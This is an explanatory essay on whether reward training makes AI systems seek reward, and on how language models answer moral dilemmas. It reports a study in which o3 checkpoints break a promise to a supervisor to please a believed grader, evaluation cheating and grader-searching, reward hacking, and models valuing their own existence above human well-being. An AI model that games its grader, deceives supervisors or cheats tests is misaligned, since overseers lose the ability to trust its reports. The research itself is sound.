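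A system can earn a lot of reward in training without aiming at reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a video-game program whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. It kept running right when the designers moved the coin.

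### Reward as a training signal and as a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that trained systems will mostly not have reward as their main goal. He calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations about rubbish that led to the action, such as "if there is rubbish in front of me, grab it". The robot may later work out that the button changes it, but its training has never strengthened a habit of acting *in order to* get the button pressed. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to pursue button presses, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

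Turner argues that training can keep whichever versions of a program get the most reward without ending with one that wants reward. His example is evolution, which selected for passing on genes yet produced people who mostly want other things. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies it. If the robot gets a reward exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, a robot that wants tidiness will score the same as one that wants reward. This is a good answer to the objection that training must produce a program that wants reward, but it gives no reason to expect the robot to want tidiness instead.

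Some theorems guarantee that a learner will eventually find the best policy for its reward if it tries every action often enough. Turner thinks these theorems have little bearing on real systems. If they applied to us, and an extremely rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, we would eventually go and get it. Real learners do not try every action, because some actions would destroy them.

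Turner also denies that reward is a kind of utility function. Utilities rank outcomes, whereas a reward is an event that changes the program. Past rewards had shaped the courier, but it turned towards the road because "road" had the higher number, without referring to those rewards. However, a program that searches possible futures for the highest predicted reward does use reward to rank them. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, but doubts that real systems resemble it. He limits his argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. Critics reply that even these methods can produce a program that plans, and that it might plan for reward.

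Language models raise a further difficulty because they learn about reinforcement learning from text before anyone trains them on reward. Unlike the rubbish robot, a language model may therefore already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. Turner has since given up his argument that such thoughts would come too late to matter, but he still expects that ordinary training will not produce a system that mainly pursues the reward signal itself.

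There is also a positive reason to expect reward-seeking. Working out what the automatic process that scores a model's answers will reward helps with nearly every kind of task, whereas a narrower habit helps with only one. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect more training on reward to make reward-seeking more common.

### A direct test

A model that optimises for its grader's approval and a model that follows its developers' intentions will behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research distinguished the two by changing what models believe about the grader.

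Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and training manuals, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. The documents describe only the preferences, not how AI systems respond to them. If each copy writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, its belief about the grader is influencing its behaviour. The researchers define reward-seeking as this sensitivity to beliefs about the grader.

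They applied the test to four checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, whether the documents set it against the users, OpenAI's leadership or an imaginary European law. When the documents set those three against one another, the results changed much less over the same period.

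In a second test, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as wanting opposite things. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
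|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint usually left the task unfinished when it believed that the grader valued honesty, so a simple drive to finish tasks cannot explain its behaviour. A commitment to honesty cannot explain it either. The checkpoint comes close to meeting Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, and its behaviour is the best evidence so far that training on reward can produce a system that aims at what gets rewarded.

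The evidence still comes from a single training run, on short tasks, with checkpoints that had not been through safety training. On the coding-style tests, the increase was clear in two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed in the other two. The documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The test cannot show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

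The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to *reward-hack*, or get a high score by means the designers did not intend. On short programming tasks, swapping the grader's preference changed the rate at which the original gpt-oss-120b used one style by 33 percentage points. The change was 86 points for the reward-hacking version. Similar training had a much smaller effect on Kimi K2.5, for which the change rose only from 2 points to 15.

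In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. As Højmark and colleagues summarise it, rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated situations too. Researchers can partly prevent this by changing the instructions during training so that the behaviour no longer violates them. The same acts then earn the same rewards, but the model learns something different from them. This fits Turner's view that a reward's effect depends on what the model was "thinking" when it received it.

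### Cheating on tasks

Reward hacking outside training is common. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports finding cheating in all its capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. All five tried to get round them, and GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1 per cent of the time.

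METR, another organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

Cheating is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than the test with invented documents, because a model might cheat to get a high score, to finish the task by any means, or out of habit. Searching for the grader is stronger evidence than cheating, though a model might also read the grader to find out what the task requires. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints searched for the grader in up to a third of runs on their tests of reward-seeking.

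### "Consequentialist" as a word for planners

Some writers on AI safety would call the late o3 checkpoint a consequentialist when it works out what the grader will reward and acts accordingly. They use the word for any system that predicts the effects of its possible actions and chooses one because its effects suit the system's goal. This includes a chess program that looks several moves ahead, but not a courier program that only looks up the highest number in a table, even if it takes the same route as one that plans.

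Safety researchers care about the difference because planners can pursue their goals by means nobody suggested. A planner with almost any goal may also notice that it is more likely to achieve that goal if it stays switched on, acquires resources or prevents people from changing the goal. Turner's robot reasons this way when it leaves the button alone so that it will keep caring about rubbish.

Planning of this kind does not commit a system to any moral doctrine. The malicious man who wants his rival to lose her job is a consequentialist in the safety researchers' sense if he works out which rumour will get her dismissed. A Kantian who sets two alarms because she has promised to be at the station by six is also a consequentialist in this sense. She predicts the effects of setting the alarms, but she does not think that good effects make it right to keep a promise. Ted could accept utilitarianism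 as the criterion of rightness and still keep his promises out of habit, without predicting anything.

We have to look at a system's moral judgements to find out whether it accepts consequentialism as a moral doctrine, or at least answers as a believer would.

### What language models say about moral dilemmas

Most of the evidence comes from asking language models about invented dilemmas. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) used 640 cases in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The groups varied in size and in the age, sex, fitness and social position of their members. Another model then sorted the reasons the tested models gave into 16 types, eight of which the researchers labelled consequentialist and eight deontological.

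Models gave more consequentialist reasons when they decided first and explained afterwards, but they saved the larger group more often when they reasoned before deciding. On average, consequentialist reasons made up about 62 per cent of those given after a decision and about 53 per cent of those given before one. On a scale from 0, for always saving the smaller group, to 1, for always saving the larger, the models scored 0.64 when they decided first and 0.79 when they reasoned first.

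Every model gave more deontological reasons when the groups were equal in size than when they were unequal. The researchers conclude that models adapt their ethical framework to the situation, but a person with a single theory could show the same pattern. A utilitarian choosing between two groups of equal size, with equally good lives ahead of them, has no welfare reason to prefer either and might well mention fairness. And many deontologists think we should save the greater number when we cannot save everyone.

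The labels are also questionable. "Egalitarianism" and "save the vulnerable" both count as deontological, but utilitarians give everyone's welfare equal weight, and prioritarians would favour saving the vulnerable on consequentialist grounds. The overlap between egalitarianism and utilitarianism may be why models that cited equality more often also tended to save the larger group. The researchers acknowledge that some reasons could fit either category.

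They also compared six *reasoning models*, which produce a long chain of thought before answering, with their closest ordinary counterparts. Five of the six gave a larger share of consequentialist reasons, and all six saved the larger group more often. This is only weak evidence that training on reward makes models consequentialist. Developers typically create reasoning models that way, but the biggest change was in a small Llama model that had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning. Its score for saving the larger group rose from 0.58 to 0.87.

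Training on people's preferences between pairs of answers made the stated reasons more deontological in three of four models, but it also made all four more likely to save the larger group. Such training can therefore move a model's stated reasons and its choices in opposite directions.

**Helping and harming.** In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) separately measured two attitudes that a utilitarian should combine. Impartial beneficence is willingness to make sacrifices for the good of everyone, including strangers. Acceptance of instrumental harm is willingness to harm some people for a greater good. They gave 15 models a questionnaire that psychologists use with people, which rates agreement from 1 to 7, and varied the instructions to cancel out the effects of wording.

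| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |

Of the 11 models with consistent answers about instrumental harm, ten rated it less acceptable than ordinary people do. Most models rated impartial beneficence higher than people do, but the higher ratings came mainly from small models, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated it lower than people do. These models are now old. Taken together, their answers favoured doing good for everyone but opposed doing harm to achieve it, which is closer to Nozick's combination of maximising and constraints than to utilitarianism.

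**Acting and refraining.** For a utilitarian, it does not matter in itself whether people die because of something we did or something we failed to do. The preprint *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that this difference affects models' answers more than people's. Its three studies each compared models with several hundred people. The models usually endorsed doing nothing in moral dilemmas, including everyday ones adapted from Reddit posts. Most models, with the exception of GPT-4o, also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice.

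The researchers compared models before and after fine-tuning, and traced both tendencies to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. That training often rewards answers people like. If the researchers are right, reward may have made these models less consequentialist, perhaps because people dislike a chatbot that recommends sacrificing someone.

**Deciding in groups.** A model may judge a moral dilemma differently after discussing it with copies of itself. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate the acceptability of breaking a moral rule for the greater good. Each model answered alone and then discussed the dilemma with one or two copies of itself. When the dilemma involved harming someone directly, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups. When the harm was indirect, discussion made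 no significant difference. The effect varied between models, and GPT-4.1 showed it only in groups of three.

Groups of people shift in the same direction, but apparently for a different reason. Earlier research suggests that they become more sensitive to consequences, whereas the groups of models either gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. Someone who stops caring about a rule will find it more acceptable to break it, even if she cares no more than before about the people who would benefit. A more utilitarian rating in such cases doesn't necessarily reflect more utilitarian reasoning.

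### Whether the answers are stable

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated an earlier study that had suggested reasoning models were becoming more utilitarian. Himmelreich asked four OpenAI models about two cases, wording the question in several ways. In the trolley case, you can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the footbridge case, you can save the five only by pushing someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers to two of the questions, "Should I do it?" and "Is it morally permissible?"

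| Model | Trolley: should I? | Trolley: permissible? | Footbridge: should I? | Footbridge: permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 7 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 2 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 97 | 5 | 9 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are not reasoning models, so reasoning does not explain which models pull the lever. GPT-4o scored low largely because it refused to answer or gave no clear answer 69 per cent of the time. Nine days earlier, supposedly the same version of the model had answered "yes" to the same question 30 per cent of the time. When Himmelreich described the footbridge case instead of only naming it, the reasoning models answered "yes" 43 and 71 per cent of the time, while the other two never did. Reasoning may therefore have some effect in that case.

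The two questions in the table are not equivalent, although Himmelreich treats the different wordings as attempts to measure the same attitude. Utilitarians think we *must* pull the lever, but many deontologists think we may, so a "yes" to the second question hardly distinguishes them. Even a "yes" to pushing someone off a bridge is ambiguous. Himmelreich cites research by Guy Kahane and colleagues in which people who gave such answers were sometimes more self-centred or antisocial, and not more concerned for everyone's good.

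More recent models are also affected by the form of a question, though in different ways. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports 1.35 million trials with ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, on 20 dilemmas that each set a cost-benefit choice against a moral rule. Huang varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, the order of the answers and the labels on them. Every model was sensitive to at least one of these details. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when it did not reason first, strongly favoured the word "no". GPT-5.6-Luna favoured an affirmative verdict, whichever label stood for it, but showed no such preference for a particular word.

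Huang also found more stable underlying attitudes. When models stated their decisions in their own words, two other models identified the same decision in 99.3 per cent of the cases that both could score. These decisions mostly matched separate ratings of how acceptable each option was. Every model sided with cost-benefit reasoning in some dilemmas and with the rule in others, so none was a consistent consequentialist. Huang did not retest the preference for doing nothing, and it is unclear how far current models share it.

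### Preferences that fit a utility function

Some researchers start without a moral theory and ask whether a model's preferences are coherent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which outcome they would prefer in each of many pairs. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property.

Because models do not always give the same answer twice, the researchers assumed that each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. If outcome *x* has an average utility of μₓ and a variance of σₓ², and similarly for *y*, the probability of choosing *x* is

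P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers found the utilities that best fitted some of the answers and used them to predict others.

This worked better in larger models. Circular preferences like Rosa's among fruit were also rarer in larger models, and in the largest they appeared in less than 1 per cent of the sets of three outcomes tested. The researchers conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

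The values themselves were often disturbing. Some models valued their own existence above human well-being, and GPT-4o gave different weights to lives in different countries. No utilitarian could accept these values, but they do not violate any axiom of decision theory. Someone who consistently values one stranger's life ten times as much as another's still has transitive preferences.

Critics doubt that answers to questions like these reveal settled preferences. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined earlier studies of models' moral choices and found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter the answers. They concluded that the earlier findings about models' morality did not hold. They did not re-examine the experiments by Mazeika and colleagues, but those also made models choose between options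 labelled A and B.

Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. This prevents a bias towards the first option from favouring either outcome, but it also hides the bias. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time, so the method will classify it as indifferent. Forcing a choice also hides any failure of completeness, as in Hammond's argument.

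The larger models' answers have some order, since random answers would produce more circular preferences. What the order shows is less certain, because a model might rank outcomes consistently when asked for a single letter but act on quite different priorities when writing code or giving advice. The late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed, and a model like that might give whichever ranking it expected the questioner to reward.

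### Firm limits in two companies' documents

AI companies also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks it to use judgement in most situations, including by weighing harms against benefits. It also lists a few hard constraints, such as never helping anyone make biological weapons that could kill large numbers of people. These are side constraints, which restrict what Claude itself may do without giving it the goal of reducing the number of such weapons in the world by any available means. Claude should keep to a constraint now even if doing so will predictably lead someone to retrain it to break one later. Nora faced the same choice when telling one lie on Monday would have saved her from telling two on Friday.

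These constraints only forbid actions, so Claude can always obey all of them at once by refusing to act. This avoids moral dilemmas like David's. He had promised to call two people at five o'clock, and refusing to act would have broken both promises.

The goals in OpenAI's April 2025 Model Spec include empowering developers and users and preventing OpenAI's models from causing serious harm. A model that simply minimised the harm it caused would cause one harm now to avoid causing two later. But the Model Spec also rules out some acts altogether, such as producing sexual content involving minors, whatever a user or developer asks. This rule limits what the model itself may produce, so the Model Spec too combines general aims with side constraints.

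Neither document establishes what training will produce. If a company rewards a model for respecting a limit, the model could learn to respect the limit or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Ordinary tests would not distinguish these two outcomes as long as the grader rewards respect for the limit.
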